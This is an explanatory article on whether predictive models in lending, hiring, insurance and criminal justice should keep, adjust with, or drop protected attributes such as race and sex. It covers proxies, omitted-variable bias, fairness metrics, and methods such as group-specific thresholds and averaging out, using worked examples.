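# Keeping or Dropping a Discriminatory Feature in Predictive Models

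## What does it mean to keep or drop a discriminatory feature?

A predictive model is a formula that uses facts about a person or thing to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, how likely a patient is to fall ill, or what a house will sell for. Banks, courts, hospitals and employment offices use such models to help decide who gets a loan, bail, treatment or a training place. The builder derives the formula from records of past cases, and if those records contain discrimination, the model can carry it into new decisions. Often the most obvious source is one column in the records, such as race, sex, or a stand-in like neighbourhood. The builder can delete that column, or keep it and use it to correct the predictions. Statisticians, lawyers and computer scientists have argued for more than a decade about which is better.

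### The basic terms

Each fact that goes into a model is a *feature*. The *label* is the recorded outcome that the builder wants the model to predict, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". At *training time*, a learning algorithm uses past cases with known labels to adjust the weights in the model's formula until its outputs are close to those labels. At *prediction time*, the weights stay fixed, and the model estimates a new applicant's label from the applicant's features alone.

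A developer can use a feature to build a model but leave it out when the model makes predictions. A bank might use race while building and checking a model, then run the model on applicants without asking their race. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that many uses of race during design do not count as discrimination at all. She treats the use of race at the moment of prediction as a separate strategy with its own legal problems.

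A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which law or morality restricts discrimination. Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* says that the list in the United States includes race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, and varies by statute. A *proxy* is a feature correlated with a protected attribute, and a model can pick up the attribute's effect through it. The usual example is neighbourhood in a segregated city. An *aware model* receives the protected attribute as an input, and an *unaware model* does not. *Fairness through unawareness* is the policy of withholding the protected attribute from the model.

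In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called the policy of dropping the feature "fairness through blindness" and described its failure in an appendix titled "Catalog of Evils". They argued that months of online activity can reveal a person's group many times over, so deleting the field that states it hides very little. The "awareness" in their title means awareness of how similar two people are for the task at hand, according to a public measure. Their rule is that similar people get similar chances. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used the policy's present name, "fairness through unawareness", and dismissed the idea as ineffective for the same reason.

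That year, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues took the intuition behind deletion more seriously. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, they proposed judging a model by whether people think its inputs are fair to use. They asked 100 American crowd workers about nine features that might help predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Only 21% thought it fair to use race. That share rose to 42% when respondents were asked to suppose that race made the estimate more accurate, and fell to 17% when they were asked to suppose that it made Black people more likely to get a high-risk rating. The sample was small and 84 of the 100 were white, but many respondents plainly cared about how the feature affected the results, which a ban on inputs does not take into account.

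In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) then wrote down the definition that most later work repeats: an algorithm is fair so long as it makes no explicit use of protected attributes. Because the definition rules out only explicit use, it puts no limit on proxies.

### Four things to do with the feature

To "keep race in the data" can mean at least three different things, and people on both sides of the argument slide between them.

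The simplest way to keep a discriminatory feature is to use it for prediction alongside the other features. The learning algorithm gives it whatever weight improves the fit. If women in the records found work less often, being a woman lowers the score. Austria used gender this way in an algorithm for allocating job training to unemployed people. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, report that officials responded to critics by saying the predictions reflected people's actual chances in the labour market.

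Adjusting with the attribute means using it to remove a distortion elsewhere in the data. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so a model that uses car colour without race overcharges them. Suppose the taste for red is X = A + U, where A is the part that comes with group membership and U is the part that comes with aggression. Then U = X − A, and a linear model can recover aggression from X and race together but not from X alone, so dropping race introduces unfairness that was not there before.

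The same researchers also compared models on survey records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from an entrance exam and earlier grades. One model included race and sex as ordinary inputs, and another left them out. A third used race and sex to estimate each student's expected exam score and earlier grades, then based its predictions on the differences between the actual and expected values. The root-mean-square errors were 0.873, 0.894 and 0.918, respectively, so the two models that used race were the most and least accurate. When the researchers simulated the same students with a different race, the predictions of the first two models changed, though less for the model that left race out. The third model is fair by this test only if its assumptions about how race affects scores hold, and Kusner and colleagues concede that data can never fully confirm such assumptions.

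Many disputes make no progress because the two sides are discussing different uses of race. One person objects that a model that uses race gives lower scores to people whom discrimination has already harmed, which is an objection to predicting with race. Another replies that race is needed to undo a distortion, which is a defence of adjusting with it. Both can be right. The argument over the Boston housing data, an old teaching dataset with a column computed from the Black share of each area's residents, is partly about which of these uses the column was suited to.

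The confusion is hard to clear up because a single weight in an ordinary regression can contain both a correction and prejudice. The insurer in the red-car story only added a column, and the weight on that column works as a correction because the group in fact has no more accidents than others. If prejudiced claims handlers had also inflated the group's recorded accidents, the same weight would be the sum of the correction and the prejudice, and no one could separate the two from the fitted model alone.

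An auditor needs the protected attribute on file, but the model doesn't have to use it. With the attribute, the auditor can compare results across groups or use the method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which scores a candidate, sets the protected attributes and their proxies to a common baseline, scores the candidate again, and flags the case if the decision changes. Without the attribute, the auditor has to guess each person's group from other data, which is a poor substitute. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that a model's outputs can be independent of the guessed group and still depend on the true one.

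The remaining option is to drop the attribute. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* describes this as the most basic fairness intervention and notes one advantage, that it gives regulators a clear record of what the model leaves out. "Dropping the feature" can mean that a company withholds race from its model but keeps it for audits, or that the company never collects race, which leaves it without race data for audits.

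### How past discrimination gets into data

Suresh and Guttag, in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), argue that "training data bias" is too broad a term to be useful and ask researchers to name the particular bias they mean. The choice between keeping and dropping a discriminatory feature depends heavily on which bias it is.

Suppose a company trains a hiring model on managers' ratings of past staff, and the managers rated women lower than men for the same work. The ratings have *label bias*, which means that the gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome of real interest differs by group. An aware model will reproduce the managers' prejudice. Routine validation will not expose the problem because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it checks whether the model predicts the recorded outcome, not whether that outcome measures what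 matters. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field and see no perfect solution. Any correction requires outside knowledge of how far off the ratings are.

Sometimes an input is biased. Suppose police search young men in one neighbourhood far more often than in another, so that two men with the same drug habits have different arrest records. A model that counts past drug arrests will overestimate the risk of the man from the heavily policed area. If the label is sound, an aware model can fit a weight that offsets the extra arrests, a correction that Corbett-Davies and colleagues call statistically straightforward. An unaware model has no such weight to fit. A sound label is hard to get in criminal justice, where the label is usually also an arrest, though they cite criminologists who find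 that arrests for violent crime may not suffer from substantial racial bias.

Data can also be biased when every entry is correct. In Kim's example, employers discriminate against a group, so its members earn less and a larger share of them default on loans. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* classes such cases as historical bias, in which data accurately record an unjust world. Better measurement cannot correct this bias. A lender whose model keeps the feature will predict default more accurately but will also reject more of the people whom the labour market has already wronged. Whether the lender, its other customers or the state should bear that burden is a moral question that statistics cannot settle.

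All of these can appear in a dataset in the same way, as a worse recorded outcome for one group. Hardt and colleagues proved that no test that relies only on predictions, outcomes and group membership can distinguish certain situations that call for different ideas of fairness. People therefore also rely on assumptions. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) uses the name "what you see is what you get" for the assumption that recorded features match the real traits with almost no distortion. Anyone who accepts this assumption has little measurement error to correct, while anyone who rejects it has to say where the distortion lies and how large it is.

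### The case on each side

The best argument for dropping the feature is that a builder who includes race or sex should have to justify it, and often the only benefit is a slightly better fit to records that discrimination helped to shape. Höltgen and Oliver show, in theory and on several datasets, that an unaware model, which leaves out the protected attribute, can narrow the gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. They ask for a clear justification whenever a model includes a protected attribute. An outsider can check that the feature was dropped by reading the feature list, without having to trust the company's motives. Ordinary people also tend to favor dropping such features. When participants in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) wrote their own criteria, 10 of the 18 about procedure demanded that certain features be excluded.

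Those who would keep the feature reply that deletion leaves the effects of discrimination in all the other columns and removes the one column that could measure or offset them. If an arrest or a test score means different things for different groups, a model without the feature treats it the same way for everyone. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) adds that group membership sometimes carries valuable information, which deletion discards. The weakness of this argument is that correction requires someone who knows about the bias and wants to remove it. A lender with race in its model can just as easily use it for profit.

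### Yardsticks

The two sides also tend to quote different measures. In the example below, which uses invented counts, a lender's model gives each of 200 applicants a predicted default risk of either 20% or 60%. The lender approves the low-risk applicants and refuses the rest. A real lender would never learn whether the refused applicants would have defaulted.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
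| Risk 20%, approved, repays | 60 | 40 |
| Risk 20%, approved, defaults | 15 | 10 |
| Risk 60%, refused, would have repaid | 10 | 20 |
| Risk 60%, refused, would have defaulted | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of decisions that match the outcome, here 145 of 200, or 72.5%. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. For default, it is 30% in group A and 40% in group B. The *selection-rate gap* is the difference between groups in the share who receive the favourable decision. The lender approves 75% of group A and 50% of group B, so the gap is 25 points.

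An *error rate* is the share of wrong decisions among people with the same true outcome. The lender refuses 10 of the 70 people in group A who would repay (14%) and 20 of the 60 in group B (33%). It approves half of those who would default in group A and a quarter in group B. *Calibration* means that predicted risks match actual rates, so about 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. The invented model is perfectly calibrated in both groups. At the lower score, 15 of 75 people in group A and 10 of 50 in group B default (20% in each). At the higher score, 15 of 25 in group A and 30 of 50 in group B default (60% in each).

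So a perfectly calibrated model refuses creditworthy people in group B more than twice as often as those in group A, and a 10-point difference in base rates becomes a 25-point difference in approval rates. The cut-off widens the gap because it turns graded risks into yes-or-no decisions.

The same split appeared in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica pointed to error rates, while the company behind the score pointed to calibration, and both had calculated correctly. In Stanford's recalculation, among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, the score had marked 42% of Black defendants as high-risk, against 22% of white defendants. At each score level, however, the two groups had similar rearrest rates.

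Accuracy, error rates and calibration all treat the recorded label as the truth. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) finds that researchers often acknowledge this assumption but rarely test it. If the lender had wrongly recorded some of group B's repaid loans as defaults, the table could look just as well calibrated. The selection-rate gap can be measured without the label, and *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found that a rule of equal selection rates is robust to biased labels, while a rule of equal true-positive rates generally is not. But equal selection rates are easy to fake. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could satisfy the rule by approving the same share of each group, but choosing qualified applicants in one and unqualified applicants in the other.

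## Does deleting the feature stop a model from using it?

A model trained without a feature can still reproduce its effect through proxies, which are other features correlated with it. For a linear regression, we can calculate how much of that effect the proxies carry.

### A regression without the group column

Suppose an employer sets wages by the rule wage = 10 + 2x − 4a, where x is years of education and a is 1 for members of a group the employer discriminates against and 0 for everyone else. Each year of education adds 2 to the wage, and being in the penalised group subtracts 4. The two groups are the same size. The favoured group averages 14 years of education and the penalised group 12, with a variance of 4 within each group.

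A regression on both x and a recovers this rule exactly. Now suppose that someone who objects to the penalty deletes a and fits wages to education alone. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, sets the slope at Cov(x, y)/Var(x), the covariance of education and wages divided by the variance of education. If the true rule is y = c + bx + da + e, where e is noise unrelated to x, then

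slope = b + d × Cov(x, a)/Var(x).

Statisticians call the extra term *omitted-variable bias*. It is zero only if there is no penalty (d = 0) or if education and group are uncorrelated. Collecting more data does not shrink it. In the example, Cov(x, a) is ½ × ½ × (12 − 14) = −0.5. The variance of education across everyone is 5, with 4 from variation within the groups and 1 from the difference between their averages. The slope is therefore 2 + (−4)(−0.5)/5 = 2.4.

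The fitted line is 2.8 + 2.4x, which predicts an average wage of 36.4 for the favoured group and 31.6 for the penalised group, a gap of 4.8. The real gap is 8, of which education accounts for 4 and the penalty for the other 4. So deleting the feature removes most of the penalty, but 0.8 of it, a fifth, remains in the predictions.

| Years of education | Wage, favoured group | Wage, penalised group | Prediction from education alone | Shortfall from favoured group's wage | Estimated chance of being in penalised group |
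|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 26 | 26.8 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 12 | 34 | 30 | 31.6 | 2.4 | 60% |
| 14 | 38 | 34 | 36.4 | 1.6 | 40% |
| 16 | 42 | 38 | 41.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 18 | 46 | 42 | 46.0 | 0 | 0% |

The last column gives the best straight-line estimate of the chance that a person belongs to the penalised group, based on education alone. The shortfall is always 4 times that estimate. The regression without the group column still applies the penalty, but spreads it across both groups according to how much each person's education resembles the penalised group's. The penalty now falls partly on people in the favoured group with little schooling, and not at all on people in the penalised group with 18 years of schooling.

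The same reasoning applies with many features. After deletion, the share of the penalty that remains in the gap between the groups equals the share of the variation in group membership that a linear regression on the remaining features can explain. Education explains a fifth of that variation here, so a fifth of the penalty remains. A bank with hundreds of columns on each customer can often explain far more, so deleting the feature removes less of the penalty.

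Žliobaitė and Custers applied this textbook result to discrimination in 2016. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) illustrates it with ten invented people who earn 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 if they are immigrants. Without the ethnicity column, the regression gives 602 plus 128 per year. It undervalues people with little education, most of whom are immigrants, and Žliobaitė concludes that deletion is "likely to amplify discrimination". That conclusion is too strong even for this example. The natives earn 760 more than the immigrants on average, 260 because of education and 500 because of the penalty. The regression without ethnicity predicts a gap of about 333, so deletion removed roughly 427 of the 500-point penalty. Žliobaitė would remove the rest by keeping the column while fitting the model and then neutralising its coefficient.

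### When the remaining features give the group away

Real data often contain much better proxies than years of education. Researchers have tested many fairness methods on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) found that removing the gender column from these records barely changed the algorithms' accuracy or the disparity between men and women. One of the remaining columns gives each person's relationship to others in the household, and two of its values are "husband" and "wife", as Sharma (2026) points out in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*.

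Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much such proxies matter when the labels are prejudiced. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the training data of several public datasets. They then trained models without the protected attribute and tested them on the original labels. They also trained a separate model to guess the attribute from the other features, and scored it by *AUROC*, which here is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

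In the Adult data, the other features predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.93. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped a fifth of the high-earning women's labels, the gap between the shares of high-earning men and women that the model correctly identified grew from 8 percentage points to 21. Flipping all of them widened it to 55. In the COMPAS data on reoffending and in Folktables, a newer set of census records, the features predicted race with an AUROC of only about 0.7, and even flipping every favourable label made no statistically significant difference to the gap.

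The false labels still did harm when proxies were weak. In Folktables, the model also identified fewer of the advantaged group's favourable cases as more labels were flipped. It could not separate the groups well enough to limit the effect to the targets of the prejudice, so it gave both groups less favourable predictions. The wage regression similarly applied part of the penalty to favoured workers with little schooling.

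### When deletion hurts the group it was meant to help

In the wage example, the coefficient on the group was a penalty, so deleting the column helped that group. Sometimes the coefficient is a bonus.

Reid and O'Callaghan simulated such a case in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. Their simulated job applicants had two recorded features, experience and gender, and a label for whether the company had hired them. About a third of the applicants were women, who tended to have less experience than equally suitable men. A model trained on both features selected a group that was 27% women. Retraining the model without gender reduced the share of women to 17% and the model's accuracy on past hiring decisions from 77% to 74%.

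This happened because the original model had a negative weight on being male, which offset men's greater experience. Without the gender column, the same number of years of experience counted equally for men and women, so the model grouped suitable women with less suitable men. Even after the deletion, experience alone was enough to predict gender with 66% accuracy (weighted to allow for the smaller number of women).

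Changing a sign in the wage rule produces the same effect. Suppose job performance equals 10 + 2x + 4a, with the same two groups and x now standing for years of experience. Both groups average 38, and a regression with the group column predicts no gap. Without that column, the slope on x falls to 1.6, and the regression wrongly predicts that the less experienced group will do worse by 3.2.

A builder considering deleting a column should first fit the model with it and check the sign of its weight. The sign shows only the net effect of any correction and any prejudice. Reid and O'Callaghan warn that their simulated hiring records may reflect bias against women, in which case a fair bonus would have been larger than the one the model learned. They also say that the effect of deletion varies by dataset, and that on some it does narrow the gap.

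A group can also be judged less accurately because the same feature predicts differently for its members. In *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, Haeri and Zweig give a hiring example in which good grades identify the qualified women and long experience identifies the qualified men. Most of the applicants are men, so a single straight-line rule that leaves out gender follows the men's pattern. It classifies 97% of the men correctly but only 64% of the women. With a separate rule for each group, every decision is correct. Haeri and Zweig designed the example to produce this result, but the problem is real, and they suggest checking for it before training. The builder compares each feature's distribution in the two groups among people with the same label. If the distributions differ a lot, one rule for everyone may fit the smaller group badly.

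### Should the proxies go too?

The obvious response is to delete the proxies as well. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* uses the name *suppression* for removing the protected attribute and every feature that correlates highly with it. Amazon's free same-day delivery is a standard example used to argue for this. The service was criticised in 2016 for passing over Black neighbourhoods, although Amazon said it had used no data on race. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) presents it as a prominent case in which leaving out the protected attribute did not work.

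Removing features that correlate with the protected attribute can reduce the effect of prejudiced labels. Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the feature with the strongest correlation and retrained the model each time. As the remaining features predicted group membership less well, false labels widened the gap between groups by less. The improvement was larger in the Adult data, where the proxies had been strong, than in Folktables.

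Deleting proxies also makes a model less accurate, because most proxies are useful for legitimate reasons. In the wage example, deleting education, the proxy, along with the group column brings the predicted gap down to zero, but only because the model now predicts a wage of 34 for everyone. Education alone had explained 90% of the variation in wages. Half of the gap that deletion removed was due to real differences in schooling, which may or may not be unjust but which the employer did not create.

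Deleting one proxy can reduce performance much less when a model has many features. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, reports that lenders usually remove a feature once they have identified it as a proxy. Using a test on Californian census data, Sharma identified education as a proxy for the category "some other race", which covered about 12% of people overall but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting education from a model of who earns more than $50,000 reduced its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks high earners above the rest, from 0.896 to 0.887. Some lenders would accept that loss to avoid a legal challenge.

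Proxies can be hard to find because a feature may reveal group membership at only a few of its values. Sharma simulated a feature for which group members made up 20% of the population but 86% of the people in one narrow range. The feature's correlation with the group was 0.02, and its AUROC for identifying the group was 0.52, so a lender that screened features by either number would have missed it. A flexible model could still treat people in that range differently. Sharma's test instead finds the range of values that most reveals membership and compares the odds of membership there with the odds in the whole population. If the builder sets the threshold at 19 times the population odds, a group that makes up 20% of the population must make up at least 83% of some range for the feature to count as a proxy. But the test examines one feature at a time, and several features that each pass can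 still identify the group when combined.

### Removing the correlation but keeping the feature

A less drastic approach is to subtract from each feature the part that group membership predicts, as Kusner and colleagues did with the law students' scores. In the wage example, the builder would replace years of education with years above or below the person's group average. The new feature is uncorrelated with group membership, and a regression on it gives the correct slope of 2.

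The predicted gap is again zero, so this method also removes the difference that education explains. Someone in the penalised group with 14 years of schooling gets a prediction of 38, while someone in the favoured group with the same schooling gets 34. This is reasonable if discrimination in schools caused the whole difference in education and the builder wants to compensate for it. Otherwise, it is a new form of unequal treatment. The method also requires the builder to know each person's group at prediction time, which deleting the feature was meant to avoid.

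Even then, a feature can be uncorrelated with group membership and still depend on it, as Sharma's simulated feature shows. A feature can have the same average in two groups but differ in spread or in the shape of its distribution, and a nonlinear model can use that difference.

Sharma proposes adjusting a proxy rather than deleting it. A separate model calculates a correction for each person from their other features and adds it to the proxy's value. It learns corrections that break up any concentration of group members within a range of values. The builder needs the protected attribute to train this model, but not afterwards. In the Californian data, a neural-network version kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that education had contributed, depending on how strongly Sharma set it to hide group membership.

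### Hiding the group inside the model

Images have no race or sex column to delete. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and bases its prediction on that list. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, trained ordinary networks to find disease in chest X-rays and could then recover the patient's recorded sex from the representation with an AUROC of 0.98.

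Many researchers have tried to train networks whose representations do not reveal the group. One common method trains a second network to predict the group from the representation, and penalises the first network when those predictions are accurate. If the method succeeds completely, the representation has the same distribution in every group. The first network's predictions depend only on the representation, so they also have the same distribution in every group, and any single cut-off selects the same share of each group.

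Selecting the same share of two groups forces a model to make errors when the groups' base rates differ. Suppose that 6% of women and 31% of men have high incomes, and a model picks out 20% of each as high earners. The model must wrongly pick at least 14 of every 100 women and miss at least 11 high earners in every 100 men. These minimum errors add up to 25 percentage points, the difference between the base rates. No other share can bring the sum below 25, because moving the share towards one group's base rate moves it away from the other's. In general, if a model selects the same share of two groups, their error rates (here the share of all decisions in a group that are wrong) must sum to at least the difference in their base rates. Parikh and colleagues take this bound from earlier work and note that all of the minimum error may fall on one group.

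They then ran experiments on five tables of records and two X-ray tasks. To study large differences in base rates, they also made versions of the data with half of the positive cases removed from the group that had fewer. For the X-rays, they removed half of the women's positive cases. In the Adult data, this produced the base rates of 6% and 31% in the example above. On the tables, they hid group membership with a method called fair normalizing flows, which maps the groups' data onto matching distributions, and they trained separate models to check how much information about the group remained.

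The table below compares ordinary models with those trained to hide the group. AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The *equalized-odds gap* measures how much the groups' error rates differ among people with the same true outcome.

| Data | AUROC, ordinary → hidden | Selection-rate gap, ordinary → hidden | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary → hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
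| Adult (income) | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 0.90 → 0.71 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit (default) | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.14 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71 → 0.64 | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

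Hiding the group nearly eliminated the selection-rate gap on every task. It also reduced accuracy, severely on the tabular data, and widened the equalized-odds gap on four of the seven tasks. On COMPAS and the X-rays, the equalized-odds gap narrowed. The Adult and crime results depend on the cut-off. Parikh and colleagues chose cut-offs that balanced the two kinds of error, around 0.2 for the Adult models. At the conventional cut-off of 0.5, hiding the group reduced the equalized-odds gap in the Adult data from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model then selected very few people of either sex. The gap also fell in the crime data, from 0.27 to 0.19, but still grew in the Dutch data, from 0.06 to 0.22.

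None of the methods hid the group completely. On the X-rays, even the best attempts left sex predictable with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported good results from hiding the group because the methods hid it only partly.

If the base rates differed because of prejudice in the records, some of what the researchers count as errors would be corrections to those records, and equal selection rates might be the better target.

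Parikh and colleagues prefer a weaker requirement, that the representation hide the group only among people with the same label. A model can then still reflect a difference in base rates. On the Adult data, this version kept an AUROC of 0.86 and reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.08, but it left a selection-rate gap of 0.17 and made calibration worse than in the ordinary model. It also has a drawback in medicine, where the sick patients in one group may tend to be sicker than those in the other. Making the two sets of patients look alike then means giving the same representation to people with different degrees of illness.

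### Hiding the attribute while forcing equal results

Many of these methods are what Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call *disparate learning processes*. These processes use the protected attribute during training to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, but the finished model does not receive it. Their appeal is as much legal as technical, because the model produces more equal results without formally treating anyone differently based on their group.

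Lipton and colleagues argue that a model without the group feature has to get that information from its other features. If those features reveal the group completely, some calculation g(x) gives the group z, and any rule f(x, z) that uses the group can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which does not mention it. The decisions are identical, so it is hard to see why one rule should be more acceptable than the other. Neural networks come close to making this substitution. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus and Kleindessner (2022) found that networks trained to equalise selection rates often did so by encoding race or gender internally. The more strictly the researchers enforced equality, the more accurately they could recover the attribute from the network.

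More often, the other features only partly reveal the group, and a model trained to equalise outcomes without seeing the group favours people who resemble its disadvantaged members, whether or not they belong to it. Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had hired purely on work experience, where men averaged about 11 years and women 5. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. When the researchers trained a model to equalise hiring rates without seeing gender, it favoured applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted long-haired men who would not have been hired on experience alone. Hiring rates were nearly equal, but accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

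No sensible employer would include hair length, but the same thing happened with real applications to a master's programme at a large American university. The faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues added discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained an ordinary model and one constrained to bring men's and women's admission rates closer together without using gender as an input. Features such as country of origin and field of interest predicted gender only weakly (AUROC 0.59). The constrained model rejected 43 students whom the ordinary model admitted. Only five of them, out of roughly 4,500 test cases, were women, but the constraint was meant to help women, and all five had features more typical of male applicants.

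Sharma's adjusted proxy is open to the same objection. Its correction depends on a person's other features, so two people with the same education can get different adjusted values because one has other features more typical of the group.

Lipton and colleagues would rather use the attribute openly, with a *group-specific threshold*, which is a different cut-off score for each group, applied after prediction. They prove that this is the most accurate way to select a fixed share of each group. Separate cut-offs select the people in each group with the highest probability of a positive label, so any other rule that selects the same shares must replace someone with a higher probability with someone with a lower one. The proof assumes that the builder knows these probabilities, and if the labels are prejudiced, the probabilities describe those labels rather than the true outcomes.

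On the admissions data, the ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The constrained model raised this to 77.6%, its maximum at any setting. Separate cut-offs did only trivially better at the same accuracy, reaching 78.3%, but they could bring the two rates almost level by giving up less than one further percentage point of accuracy.

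## How can a retained feature be used to correct for past discrimination?

Setting a separate cut-off for each group uses the protected attribute after the model has made its predictions. A builder can also use the attribute earlier, either before training, to rebalance the records, or while fitting the model, to stop the other features from absorbing its effect. These methods need different data, and each corrects some kinds of bias but leaves others in place or makes them worse.

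### Averaging out

*Averaging out* means training a model with the protected attribute, then predicting for everyone with that attribute replaced by its population average effect. The builder first fits a model m(x, a) to past cases, where a is a person's group and x stands for the other features. For each new person, the builder calculates what the model would predict if that person belonged to each group in turn, leaving x unchanged. The final prediction is the average of these results, weighted by each group's share of the population, P(a):

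prediction(x) = Σₐ m(x, a) P(a)

The builder has to know the group of each person in the training data. At prediction time, the builder needs only each group's share of the population, so new applicants never have to state their group.

In the wage example, m(x, a) is 10 + 2x − 4a. For someone with x years of education, the model predicts 10 + 2x if they are placed in the favoured group and 6 + 2x if they are placed in the penalised group. Each group is half the population, so averaging the two predictions gives 8 + 2x for everyone. The average prediction is then 36 for the favoured group and 32 for the penalised group. This gap of 4 comes entirely from the two-year difference in schooling. The gap is 8 in the records and 4.8 after simple deletion.

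The slope is 2 again, not 2.4, because the model was fitted with the group column, which kept the penalty out of the schooling coefficient. Compared with deleting the column, this raises the prediction for people with 10 years of schooling from 26.8 to 28 and lowers it for people with 18 years from 46 to 44.

If the employer only wants to rank applicants for a fixed number of posts, averaging out makes no difference in this example, because both 2.8 + 2.4x and 8 + 2x rank them by schooling. Averaging out can change a linear model's ranking only when the model has several features and deletion has distorted some of their weights more than others.

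The economists Pope and Sydnor proposed the method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) as an alternative to banning contentious variables such as postcodes and credit scores. They reported that it removes proxy effects and predicts better than a ban. Their data came from an American scheme that predicts which unemployed people are likely to use up their benefits and sends them to services such as job-search assistance.

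### Insurance prices

European Union law requires insurers to set gender-neutral prices, and actuaries have worked out the method in most detail. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, show that deleting the attribute also produces an average over groups, but with different weights. A well-fitted model without the attribute predicts

Σₐ m(x, a) P(a | x),

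where P(a | x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to group a. So the unaware model in effect guesses each person's group from the other features. Averaging out replaces P(a | x) with P(a), the same for everyone, which removes the guess.

The example is a health insurer whose customers differ in gender and smoking habits. Exposure measures how much cover the insurer provided, and rates and prices are expected claims per unit of exposure.

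| | Women: claims / exposure | Men: claims / exposure | Price with gender deleted | Averaged-out price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 / 133 = 0.241 | 4 / 24 = 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 28 / 131 = 0.214 | 48 / 301 = 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Women claim more than men, and they make up 85% of smokers but 30% of non-smokers. When the insurer deletes gender, smokers pay 0.053 more than non-smokers, largely because most smokers are women. Averaging gender out instead cuts the difference to 0.016. Women pay 53.6% of total costs if the insurer prices by gender, 47.8% if it deletes gender, and 45.7% if it averages gender out.

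The averaged-out prices bring in 110.77 for every 112 of claims, a shortfall of about 1%. The wage example had no shortfall because the penalty was the same at every level of education, but here the difference between women and men is larger among smokers. Lindholm and colleagues remove the shortfall by giving women a weight of 48.3% in the average instead of their actual share, 44.8%.

The averaged-out price is also sensitive to thin data. The rate for male smokers comes from four claims but gets 55% of the weight in the price for all smokers. One more claim from that group would raise the averaged-out price by more than 11%, from 0.200 to 0.223, while the price with gender deleted would rise by less than 3%. Some combinations have no data at all. If one value of an education feature is "girls' college", the insurer has no men with that value from whom to estimate a rate. Lindholm and colleagues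 suggest either dropping the feature or assuming that gender has the same proportional effect at every college, though nobody can check that assumption.

Insurers also often don't know which protected group a customer belongs to. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a neural network that takes only the unprotected features as input and produces a separate price for each possible group. The network also learns to predict the group of customers who have not stated it, so their records still contribute to training. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every customer's group was known. When the group was missing for many customers, it did much better than a network trained only on the complete records.

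### Pretrial release in New York

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) used averaging out to predict the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date. They used 264,379 cases of Black and white men arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Every input they tested was correlated with race, including age, current charge and prior convictions, so a rule against correlated inputs would have excluded them all.

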